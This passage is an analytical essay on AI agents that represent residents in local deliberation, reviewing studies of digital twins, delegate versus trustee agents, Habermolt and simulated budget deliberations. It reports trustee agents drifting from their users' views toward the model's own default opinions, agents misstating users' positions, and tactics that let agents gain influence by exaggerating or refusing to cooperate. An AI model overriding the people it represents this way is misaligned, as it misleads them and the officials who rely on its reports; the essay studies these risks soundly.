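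The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which made past choices unusually informative. Few residents have voted on thirteen bus lane proposals, so an agent might have only a few petitions and an old comment about potholes to go on. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay on AI and democratic design, imagines also using location data to see whether a new bike lane has changed someone's commute, and concedes that this sounds invasive. Such data might show that a bus lane would slow the renter's drive to the supermarket, but not whether she would accept that for a faster bus.

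Inferring a user's views from those of similar people requires the least input from her. A language model given her age, education and politics can always produce an answer, even about a street she has never heard of. An agent with no better information may therefore fall back on this method, and its answer may look no different from one based on a long interview.

### How accurate the predictions are

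The 2024 Brazilian study by Gudino and colleagues is an early test of inferring a person's views from those of similar people. In an online experiment, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from a list of 67. The researchers trained models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half, for whom the models were given only facts such as age, education, location and political leaning. The best model predicted 76.7 percent of the choices, and three others predicted 69 or 70 percent. The models mostly did better than assuming that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. All six models were better at predicting liberals than conservatives, and graduates than non-graduates.

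*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, presents it as a test of predicting a citizen's views on proposals they have not yet evaluated. But the models had learned from other volunteers' answers about the same 67 proposals. Nobody has yet given an opinion on the renter's bus lane, so her agent would have no such answers to learn from.

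Newer tests use much richer information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to 150 survey questions without seeing those answers.

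| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts predicted people's answers barely better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Adding the interview raised accuracy by nine points, and most of that gain remained when the researchers removed 80 percent of the transcript, which suggests that a half-hour interview might work nearly as well. A second model, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 75.2 percent, but a city would have to survey many people about a bus lane before it could train such a model.

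The last row of the table matters because people give the same answer twice only 79.5 percent of the time, and an agent can hardly be expected to do better. Researchers therefore often divide an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By that measure, the combined interview and survey score about 92 percent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives the accuracy of the basic twins in Twin-2K-500 as 71.7 percent, or 87.7 percent of human consistency. The adjusted figures are useful for comparing studies, but a user should look at the raw ones, since an agent with 72.8 percent accuracy is wrong on more than one question in four.

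An agent can also have a low average error without knowing anything specific to its user. If everyone on a street wants the potholes filled and nobody wants higher fees, a twin that gave these answers for every resident would look accurate but be useless on the bus lane, where neighbours disagree. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore measures whether twins can tell people apart on the same question. The correlation between twins' answers and those of their humans was modest, about as strong as that between height and intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality tests, where many models kept their average error low by giving answers close to the typical ones.

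Park and colleagues also checked for this. Their demographic twins agreed with a twin given no personal information 75 percent of the time, and with the actual person only 61 percent of the time. With interviews and surveys, agreement with the person rose to 73 percent and agreement with the uninformed twin fell to 64 percent. So a good interview does give the agent information about the individual, but a demographic profile is not enough.

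### From a questionnaire to a hearing

Most survey questions concern things people have had years to think about, such as religion or trust in Congress. Even so, the interviews in Park and colleagues' study contained a direct answer to only about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Interviews would probably cover a question about one particular street less often.

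Prediction is also harder when people have something at stake. The same participants played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions using both sources were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions using demographic facts and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. Someone who tells an interviewer that she supports public transport may feel differently when it removes the parking space outside her door.

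People at a hearing are also expected to give reasons, and an agent can get its user's reasons wrong even when its position is defensible. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, helped 12 people in Britain design agents to represent their views on household energy. One participant opposed a proposal because, without a fail-safe, a sick child might be left in the cold. Her agent supported it, while asking for "strong transparency and safeguards". Their concerns were fairly similar, but hers was specific enough for an official to act on, and the agent's was not. Fell's agents generally talked about principles where the participants had talked about their families and routines.

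The agent would also need to know how strongly its user feels. When the agents from Hall's class traded votes in their simulated legislature, one switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected she had taught it what she believed without teaching it to hold out under pressure. A yes-or-no survey doesn't measure how firmly someone holds a view, which the agent would need to know as soon as a developer offered to keep half the parking spaces.

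### Judging an agent by the outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a different standard. They argue that copying a person's every sentence asks too much, since wording often makes no difference to the decision. Matching individual answers can also ask too little, because small errors may build up as a discussion goes on. On their account, an agent represents someone well if the group ends up with an outcome that is just as good for the people in it as the one they would have reached themselves. In simplified form, the agent's error is

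max | *E*[*u*(outcome with the people)] − *E*[*u*(outcome with their agents)] |

where *u* is how much a person likes the outcome, *E* is the average over the ways the discussion might go, and "max" picks the decision procedure in which the gap is largest.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a common statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms and tested them on people whom the models had not seen in training. The models could read each person's opinion on the question, which made the task easier than predicting the opinion itself. The revised statements scored about as well with the trained models' criticisms as with the participants' own, but clearly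 worse with those of untrained models. Another model produced the scores by estimating how much each participant would agree, and no participant read the new statements.

Replacing one person's criticism mattered much less than replacing everyone's, apparently because the mediator tended to ignore outliers. This is a weakness in using outcomes as the test, because an agent can misrepresent a lone dissenter without changing the outcome if the procedure ignores her anyway. City councils may be an extreme case. Most votes in the California recordings were unanimous, so an agent could probably argue the opposite of what its user thinks on most items without affecting the result, though the user would still have good reason to be angry. Jarrett and colleagues' definition guards against this by taking the worst case over many procedures, but their experiment used only one. They also say they built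 the agents for simulation and do not want them to replace people in real decisions.

### When the user has no view yet

All these tests compare the agent's answer with one the person gave. A person may not yet have an answer to a new local question, and talking to the agent can help her form one, which is sometimes useful. A participant in Fell's study who opposed automated control of his appliances realised, on reading his agent's response, that he only minded when somebody else was in control. Others thought the agent had put things better than they had, and some changed their minds to match it. When a user and her agent agree, therefore, the agent may have learned her view or she may have adopted the agent's. As *Democracy on Mars 3* points out, it is hard to say where helping people sort out their contradictions ends and persuading them begins.

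Users are not good at judging how accurately their agents represent them. Ten of Fell's 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when they and their agents separately answered a new set of questions, the share of matching answers ranged from nearly all to almost none. Fell thinks the process encouraged too much trust, because people had corrected the agent's description of them and watched its answers improve, but never saw it fail on a subject that the interview hadn't covered. Ellis and Huang's subjects had to choose which of their two agents would act for them, and they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

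Given these results, users' satisfaction with an agent is weak evidence that it represents them accurately. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents interviewed 746 Americans and spoke for them in discussions of AI policy. The participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. They may well be right, but testing an agent's accuracy requires answers that the user gave before seeing the agent's.

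### Delegates and trustees

If the renter has no view on the bus lane, her agent could say so, or it could work out what would be good for her. Political theorists have argued for centuries about which of these a representative should do. A delegate repeats what the people represented say they want, and a trustee judges what is good for them. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representatives must use their own judgment in the interest of the people they represent, but should not keep going against those people's wishes without a good explanation.

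Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a language model takes each role. They had GPT-4o invent biographies of 100 varied Americans, and then had four models vote for these people on policy proposals. As a delegate, the model read the biography and predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for the person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it did this for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores as

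*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅

where *α* sets how much the future counts. The trustee voted yes if *U* was higher for yes than for no.

The choice of *α* can decide the vote. Suppose, with invented scores, that the bus lane is worth 30 to the renter in the first five years, because of the construction and lost parking, then 50 in the next period and 60 in each of the four later periods. Keeping the street as it is is worth 50 in every period. If *α* is 1, the lane wins by 320 to 300. If *α* is 0.5, it loses by about 98 to 83. The renter might never learn that her agent had an *α* or who set it.

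Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without a biography. On issues where experts disagree, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards these default opinions. GPT-4o voted with its default 63 percent of the time as a delegate and 83 percent as a trustee. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Votes changed most for people who had initially disagreed with the model.

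| Invented voters | Votes matching the model's default, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

One benefit of trusteeship was that trustees generally voted with experts more often than delegates did on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. But the models' default opinions matched the experts' on all five subjects, so the same drift could explain this result too, and the study's design can't distinguish good judgment from a drift toward those defaults.

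The study measures how far the trustee's votes moved from the delegate's predictions, which might themselves have been wrong. Because the voters were invented, it can't show how often either kind of agent agreed with its user. The study's models are also old by now. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean when Claude Opus 5.5 predicted real people's answers from interviews and surveys, which is reassuring about delegates. This is little evidence about trustees, since nobody asked the model what would be good for these people.

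Most local questions look more like immigration than fluoride, because experts can't settle whether a street needs parking more than buses. On these questions, a resident would probably want a delegate, and might want a trustee's advice before she makes up her mind. Burke's voters at least knew that he was using his own judgment, and could choose someone else at the next election.

### Errors that all point the same way

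An agent that misreports its user's views mostly harms that user, but when thousands of agents make the same mistake, the council misjudges what the city's residents think.

Suppose 48 percent of residents support the bus lane and 52 percent oppose it. If agents report every supporter correctly but misreport 10 percent of opponents as supporters, measured support is 48 + 5.2 = 53.2 percent, and the majority has flipped. Misreporting 4 percent of opponents would be enough to flip it.

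Now suppose that the agents are equally likely to get either side wrong. They report 90 percent of supporters correctly, which gives 43.2 points, and add 10 percent of opponents, which gives 5.2. Measured support is 48.4 percent. The true majority survives, and its lead shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. In general, if *s* is true support, *a* the share of supporters whom agents misreport and *b* the share of opponents, then

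measured support = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

When the error rates *a* and *b* are equal, the agents' errors multiply the lead by 1 − 2*a*. This shrinks the lead but keeps the order the same, as long as the agents are right more than half the time.

Adding more users reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors that agents share. With 1,000 users and independent errors of 10 percent, chance would reverse this result about 4 percent of the time, and with 10,000 users almost never. But if the errors all favour the bus lane, measured support stays at about 53 percent however many people sign up, and a larger sample makes the wrong result look more convincing.

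Agents will probably share errors, since many will run on the same few models. On one of Fell's questions, about slowing down the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce, whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the user opposed it. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common this is. No participant could have spotted the pattern, because each saw only one agent. The agents' answers were also more alike than the humans', as were agents' opinions on Habermolt. Fell's agents did best on questions where the humans mostly agreed, which are the questions where a council needs agents least.

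### Does the agent know when it doesn't know?

An agent that is wrong one time in four could still be useful if it could identify the doubtful answers. Its confidence is calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. If only 60 percent are right, the agent is overconfident and should consult its user more often.

To test this, a developer could have residents answer a set of real local questions in private, and have their agents assign a probability to each possible answer. The Brier score measures the error. For a yes-or-no question, it is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the agent gave to yes, and *y* is 1 if the user said yes and 0 if the user said no. An agent that gives an answer 90 percent scores 0.01 if that answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A prediction of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a confident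 mistake scores much worse than an admission of uncertainty.

Calibration alone doesn't show that an agent can predict what an individual user would say. If 60 percent of the city supports bus lanes, an agent that answers "60 percent" for every user is perfectly calibrated but can't tell supporters from opponents. Park and colleagues therefore collected such probabilities for 200 of their participants and compared the Brier score with what a forecaster would get from the overall distribution of answers. An agent that can't predict a user's answers better than the citywide figure does should not speak for that user.

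The questions should include some on which the user has no opinion, and they should allow "no view" as an answer. Fell's participants sometimes chose neither side, but their agents never did. It also helps to ask people again two weeks later, because an agent should be less sure about questions on which its user wavers. Swapping the order of the options is another simple check. If an agent's answer changes when "keep the parking" comes first, that answer is not a reliable guide to what the user thinks. Some of the models in the Brazilian study gave the same answer in both orders less than 70 percent of the time.

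A single user can't do much of this testing, because with ten questions, an agent whose true accuracy is 73 percent could easily score anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. Developers would have to pool results from many users and then break them down by party, income and education, since an agent that is well calibrated on average could still be overconfident about conservatives or renters.

Habermolt's autonomous mode needs a test of this kind, because the agents themselves judge which discussions they know enough to join. A fair test would have users answer questions from the discussions their agents joined and from the ones their agents skipped. If the agents predict the users' answers equally well in both cases, they can't tell which discussions they know enough to join.

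## What happened when agents deliberated for people?

An agent that joins a group discussion has to predict its user's answer and also argue her case to other agents, and the group has to agree on an outcome. Two studies from 2026 best show how this works in practice. Low and colleagues opened Habermolt to the public and observed what people's agents did there. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran thousands of simulated discussions and then asked people how they liked being represented.

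### How Habermolt reaches a group statement

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, and its 159 agents had posted 2,404 opinions. Most agents ran on the platform itself, but people could also connect their own.

The interview is meant to feel like a casual chat, so the agent is instructed to keep its messages short and ask one question at a time. It is also instructed to save anything meaningful about the person's values to its memory. The agent's choice of question can still influence the answer. In Low and Duys's example, a proposal to ban social media for under-15s, a parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. They did not measure this effect, but survey designers would expect it.

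To join a deliberation, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It must state the user's position in the first sentence and may not use "however" or any other hedge. Low and colleagues set these rules because they wanted one person's view, and language models tend to write balanced summaries. If the agent's memory gives no clear signal, it should say that it has no clear position.

Agents can read everyone's opinions, and an agent that thinks the group has overlooked something important can propose a statement for everyone to adopt. Every agent then ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time. Suppose 100 agents rank three statements about the renter's bus lane.

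| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All-day lane | Rush-hour lane | Keep parking |
| 35 | Rush-hour lane | Keep parking | All-day lane |
| 25 | Keep parking | All-day lane | Rush-hour lane |

A statement would win if it beat both of the others, but none does. The all-day lane beats the rush-hour lane by 65 to 35, the rush-hour lane beats parking by 75 to 25, and parking beats the all-day lane by 60 to 40.

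The Schulze method breaks this circle by linking victories into chains and rating each chain by its weakest victory. The all-day lane beats the rush-hour lane with a strength of 65, and the rush-hour lane beats parking with a strength of 75, so the chain from the all-day lane to parking has a strength of 65. Parking beats the all-day lane directly with a strength of only 60, so the all-day lane ranks above parking. The rush-hour lane's only chain to the all-day lane runs through parking, with victories of 75 and 60, and so has a strength of 60. That is weaker than the all-day lane's direct victory of 65, so the all-day lane ranks above the rush-hour lane too and wins overall.

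This is a reasonable way to break the circle, but 60 of the 100 agents preferred keeping the parking to the winner. A council would want to know that, and a single winning statement would not show it.

Agents can propose new statements at any time, but the method needs a complete ranking from everyone, so the platform inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking. The agent can move it at its next check. Until then, an agent that had ranked four statements counts as preferring the new one to two of them, although it has never compared them. Low and colleagues consider the middle an unbiased starting point. That is probably right, but a ranking can then include preferences that neither the user nor the agent has expressed.

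### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. It compares two texts as vectors (lists of numbers) and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on a timer | 0.745 | 766 |
| Connected from outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
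| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had posted on their own initiative began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a "substantial" memory of their user, but Low and colleagues set the threshold for that at 200 characters, about two sentences. Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions.

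The agents' opinions were probably alike because an agent with little information about its user's view of a topic falls back on its model's usual answer. Agents from outside the platform presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike, so the problem is probably not limited to one company's model.

The benefit of the interview is less certain. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users chose whether to have one. People who complete an interview about a topic may already hold more unusual views on it. Variety also doesn't prove accuracy, because an agent could misstate each person's views in a different way. A better test would assign users to interviews at random and then ask them what they think.

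### Statements that a city could act on

A group statement is useful to a city if it reflects what people want and is specific enough to carry out. Low and colleagues tested whether Habermolt's process achieves both by comparing it with nine other methods, using the opinions from ten deliberations. In the simplest alternative, one language model read all the opinions and wrote a statement.

Two other language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged whether a method's statement fitted each individual agent's profile and opinion better than a baseline statement from the simple method. They also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for text that reads like legislation. "The city should value public transport" would score about 1. A statement that the transport department must open a weekday bus lane by 1 September and publish journey times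 every month would score about 4.

| Method | Preferred to baseline (OpenAI judge) | Preferred to baseline (Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI judge) | Actionability (Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's process | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model, baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict. A statement that every agent recognises has to stay close to what they all share, which makes it vague. If it names a deadline or a responsible body, some agents will no longer recognise it. This is plausible, and both judges' scores point that way, but they differ on how much popularity a specific statement loses. In the OpenAI judge's comparisons, the specific statement lost to the baseline about three-quarters of the time. The Anthropic judge rated it nearly as popular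 as Habermolt's and about twice as actionable, which would be a very good result for a city. With ten deliberations and no human judges, it is hard to say which judge is right.

Low and Duys compare their own process to a popularity contest that produces bland statements nobody objects to. One remedy Low and colleagues suggest is to have a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. But the model would then be adding details that no agent had ranked, and people on the renter's street would fight mainly about the details. Most neighbours could endorse "better buses with fair access to parking" and still disagree about individual parking spaces.

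### Who came back to check

Habermolt relies on users to correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 people who had posted an opinion through an agent had ever revised one.

The platform tries to bring people back with a weekly email. A language model compares the agent's unreviewed actions with its memory of the user and puts the one most likely to misrepresent her at the top of the email. This can catch an opinion that conflicts with the memory, but not a mistake in the memory itself, because the model checks the actions only against that memory.

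Low and colleagues recorded 15 complaints from users about what their agents had written, roughly half of them after a special reminder email. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. The ban on hedging may well have contributed, since it forces an agent to sound certain about things its user only half believes. Others wanted to add a position the agent had left out. One user said of a passage of expert prose, "I don't even know what this is saying."

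Complaining to the agent didn't always fix a draft. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent's new draft conceded this but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Users saved 9 revisions and had written substantial parts of 2 of them by hand.

A successful correction updates the agent's memory, which improves its future opinions but doesn't change those it has already given in other deliberations. If the agent had misstated the renter's view of parking in a dozen discussions, she would have to find and fix each one. This burden grows with the agent's activity, even though a more active agent should save her more time. The platform also can't distinguish edits that fix an agent's error from edits that reflect a user's change of mind.

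A revision rate of 8 in 91 could mean that the other users were satisfied, or that they never looked. Low and Duys think people did not bother because nothing depended on the result. A resident whose agent had just endorsed a bus lane outside her door would have more reason to check. But people who sign up for an experimental deliberation website are probably more curious about their agents than most residents would be. Habermolt can also recompute its result whenever someone makes a correction, whereas a user who reads the email after a council has voted is too late to change the result.

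Checking an agent's work can make the result worse when the agent is better at the task than its user. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, coach them or act for them. The AI's proposals created more total gain for the group than the players' own. When the AI only advised or coached, players often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to trading as people usually do. But those games had known payoffs, so an edit that lowered the total was clearly a mistake. With a bus lane, only the renter knows, and only roughly, what it is worth to her, and the agent learns this from her edits.

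### Which agents get their way

Low and Duys warn that people could game a platform like theirs by sending several agents or by telling an agent to take a more extreme position. Anthis and colleagues tested whether a user can gain influence just by instructing her agent differently.

The study began with groups of five agents, each representing an invented American with a detailed life story. Each agent interviewed its persona, played by another language model, and then argued for that persona's views. A neutral model called the Policy Writer drafted a policy and revised it after each round.

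In the first 1,000 deliberations, the agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. They agreed quickly, ending every discussion at the earliest round allowed. Of the final policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action. Personas found the rule they had most wanted in 90 percent of the policies they were shown from their own groups, but also in 69 percent of those from groups in which they had no agent. Much of their satisfaction therefore depended little on being represented.

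Anthis and colleagues therefore gave the agents something to disagree about. Each group had to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, the choices were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. The researchers measured a persona's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one the persona wanted:

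similarity = 100 − ½ (|*p*₁ − *g*₁| + |*p*₂ − *g*₂| + |*p*₃ − *g*₃| + |*p*₄ − *g*₄|)

where *p* is the percentage that the persona wanted for each priority and *g* is what the group gave it. If a persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chose 25 percent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 of these deliberations, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and model. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated the percentages their personas wanted, or spoke later in the round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with no clear difference among the three other models.

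A second experiment measured the size of each effect in 6,000 deliberations among agents that all ran on Google's Gemini models. The figures below for message length and cooperation are based on the assumption that the average effect holds across the whole range tested.

| Change | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
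| Stating the percentages wanted | 2.5 |
| Stating exaggerated percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaking last in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

Writing long messages instead of very short ones brought more than half as much benefit as having an agent at all. A group's budget was on average 75.0 percent similar to what each of its own personas wanted and 68.8 percent similar to what outsiders wanted on the same topic, so being represented added about 6.2 points.

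It made no difference whether an agent used structured logic or told personal stories. Reassuringly, exaggeration helped a persona less than honest numbers did in the main experiment, and no more than they did in the Gemini experiment. A user who wants influence would do best to tell her agent to speak at length, hold its position and be precise. If most users did this, the advantage would presumably shrink, and residents who had left their agents on the polite default setting would fare worst.

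The same Gemini model wrote the final budget in both experiments, so some of these effects may come from that model's biases. A model that redrafts a policy after reading a transcript could easily give too much weight to whatever is longest or most recent. A city could avoid this by averaging the budgets that residents ask for, but then nobody's reasons would count, so deliberating would be pointless. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but have not yet tested this.

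### How people rated being represented

Anthis and colleagues then recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas to match the American population. Each of the 746 participants went through three processes in random order, helping to divide a budget on a different AI policy topic in each.

In direct discussion, the participant argued with four AI agents playing other people. In the agent process, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews, and wrote the budget on its own. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, the agent process 6.9, and the single-AI process 6.1.

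Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. But they measured satisfaction in three ways, and the share of the gap closed depends on the measure. The table gives the gains over the single AI in standard deviations and the share of the gap they imply.

| Measure | Gain with an agent | Gain with direct discussion | Share of gap closed |
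|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68 percent figure is the most favourable of the three for satisfaction. People clearly preferred an agent to a single AI, but preferred speaking for themselves to either. On fairness, the difference between having an agent and speaking for oneself was small enough to be due to chance.

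More accurate agents might not close the rest of the gap, because participants' views of how accurately their agent had represented them explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. Some missed being involved, including one who "felt like I had no agency in the discussion". Others were glad to have an agent because they had struggled to keep up with the AI speakers when they took part directly.

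Participants whose agents were told to be less cooperative were also more inclined to prefer the agent process to direct discussion, and one participant with a less assertive agent felt it had been "steamrolled". In the simulations, uncooperative agents also achieved more of their goals. A company selling civic agents would therefore have two reasons to make them stubborn, although a group of stubborn agents may be worse at finding a compromise. Participants seem to have seen the danger, since 80 percent were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

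Participants gave their preferred budget before and after each process. It changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. Part of this change is probably noise, because people's answers vary each time they are asked. But noise should affect both processes about equally, so the 1.5-point difference is better evidence than either total. It suggests that people reconsider slightly less when an agent argues for them, which matters if deliberation is partly meant to change minds. The budgets show only how far people moved, not whether the change was for the better.

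The study doesn't show how agents compare with a real public meeting, because even in direct discussion the participant was the only human. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to imagine discussing the topic with other humans instead, opinion split evenly between doing that and sending an agent. The topics were also unlike most local business. People dividing an imaginary budget for AI and education don't risk losing a parking space or have to face a neighbour afterwards, and no government was going to act on the result.

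High ratings are also weak evidence that a process has become fairer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided a charity budget in two experiments, with 204 and 675 participants. People preferred discussions that an AI facilitated, mainly because these felt more inclusive. Yet neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation, and the groups came no closer to consensus.

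### Closer to a real city vote

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which residents' own agents deliberated in an official city or state process. The nearest evidence comes from Aarau, a Swiss town that let residents vote in 2023 on how to spend part of its budget. Only 1,703 of the 14,310 eligible people took part. Researchers used data from the vote to simulate what would have happened if AI had voted on behalf of people who didn't.

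People who don't vote leave no real votes to compare with an AI's predictions, so *Generative AI voting* (2024) used survey answers to pick out the actual voters who most resembled likely abstainers. The simulation removed their votes, replaced them with AI predictions in some runs, and checked how close the result came to the original.

The voting rule mattered. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among voters and spends each voter's share only on projects they voted for. For example, if 1,000 people voted on a budget of 100,000 francs, each would control 100 francs, so a playground costing 20,000 francs would need at least 200 supporters. The usual method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so a narrow majority can control nearly all the spending.

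*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) summarises this work, which grew to more than 50,000 AI voters in 363 scenarios, some of them based on American presidential elections. AI votes did more to restore the full result when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced voters in general. Some projects won only if AI represented abstainers, and rules like equal shares kept those projects among the winners better than majority voting did. A plausible reason is that under equal shares a wrong prediction about one voter misdirects only that voter's share, while under majority rule a few wrong votes can change how the whole budget is spent.

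This can help a city choose a voting rule, but it is weaker evidence about agents. The AI voters predicted choices without deliberating, and no resident had authorised them or could correct them. The people they replaced had cared enough to vote and fill in surveys, so people who actually abstain may be harder to predict.

A project at the MIT Media Lab deals more closely with local government, but its agents do not act for residents either. Li's *Agent City Hall* describes a simulation in which models of residents, developers and policymakers debate zoning and adjust their positions, so that planners can see where these groups might agree. Li has not reported a trial with a city.

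Governments mostly use AI in public participation for tasks other than deliberating on people's behalf. *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, part of a 2026 OECD report, reviews 50 cases from 22 countries. The most common uses are translation, chatbots and software that sorts comments. The review calls existing uses of agents for participation "very limited" and mentions agents that citizens own only as a future possibility. The cases came from desk research, so the review could have missed a small local trial.

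One of its cases shows how governments and civic groups now use AI in deliberation. In late 2024, organisers in Deschutes County, Oregon, invited 12,500 residents to a civic assembly on youth homelessness and selected 30 who roughly reflected the county's population. AI transcribed the discussions and helped the facilitators make sense of them. The residents debated the issue themselves over two weekends and agreed on 23 recommendations, each with more than 77 percent approval.

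## What can officials learn from comments that cost nothing to make?

Before a vote in June 2025, the agency that regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles received over 20,000 emails opposing its plan to phase down gas heaters. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. A consultant had hired an advocacy company, which advertises AI tools, to run the campaign. Three people later told agency staff that they knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. The case has become the standard example of AI flooding public comment, though nobody has established that AI wrote the emails.

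### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District had spent nearly two years on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace, and set rising targets for electric ones. District staff estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. On 6 June the board rejected the rules 7 to 5. It then voted to consider alternatives, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

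Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the first Los Angeles Times report, traces the emails to CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid for it.

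It is still unclear who or what wrote the emails. The Los Angeles Times could not find out how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using it in this campaign, as Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, although he confirmed that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. He has an obvious interest in denying it, but a campaign could generate this many emails without AI. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4 percent, which an ordinary one-click campaign might achieve.

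Later accounts have exaggerated what happened. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the bill's author as saying that AI generated at least 20,000 comments. It also quotes local governments as saying that "many" people told the district they were unaware of their messages, although the actual number was three.

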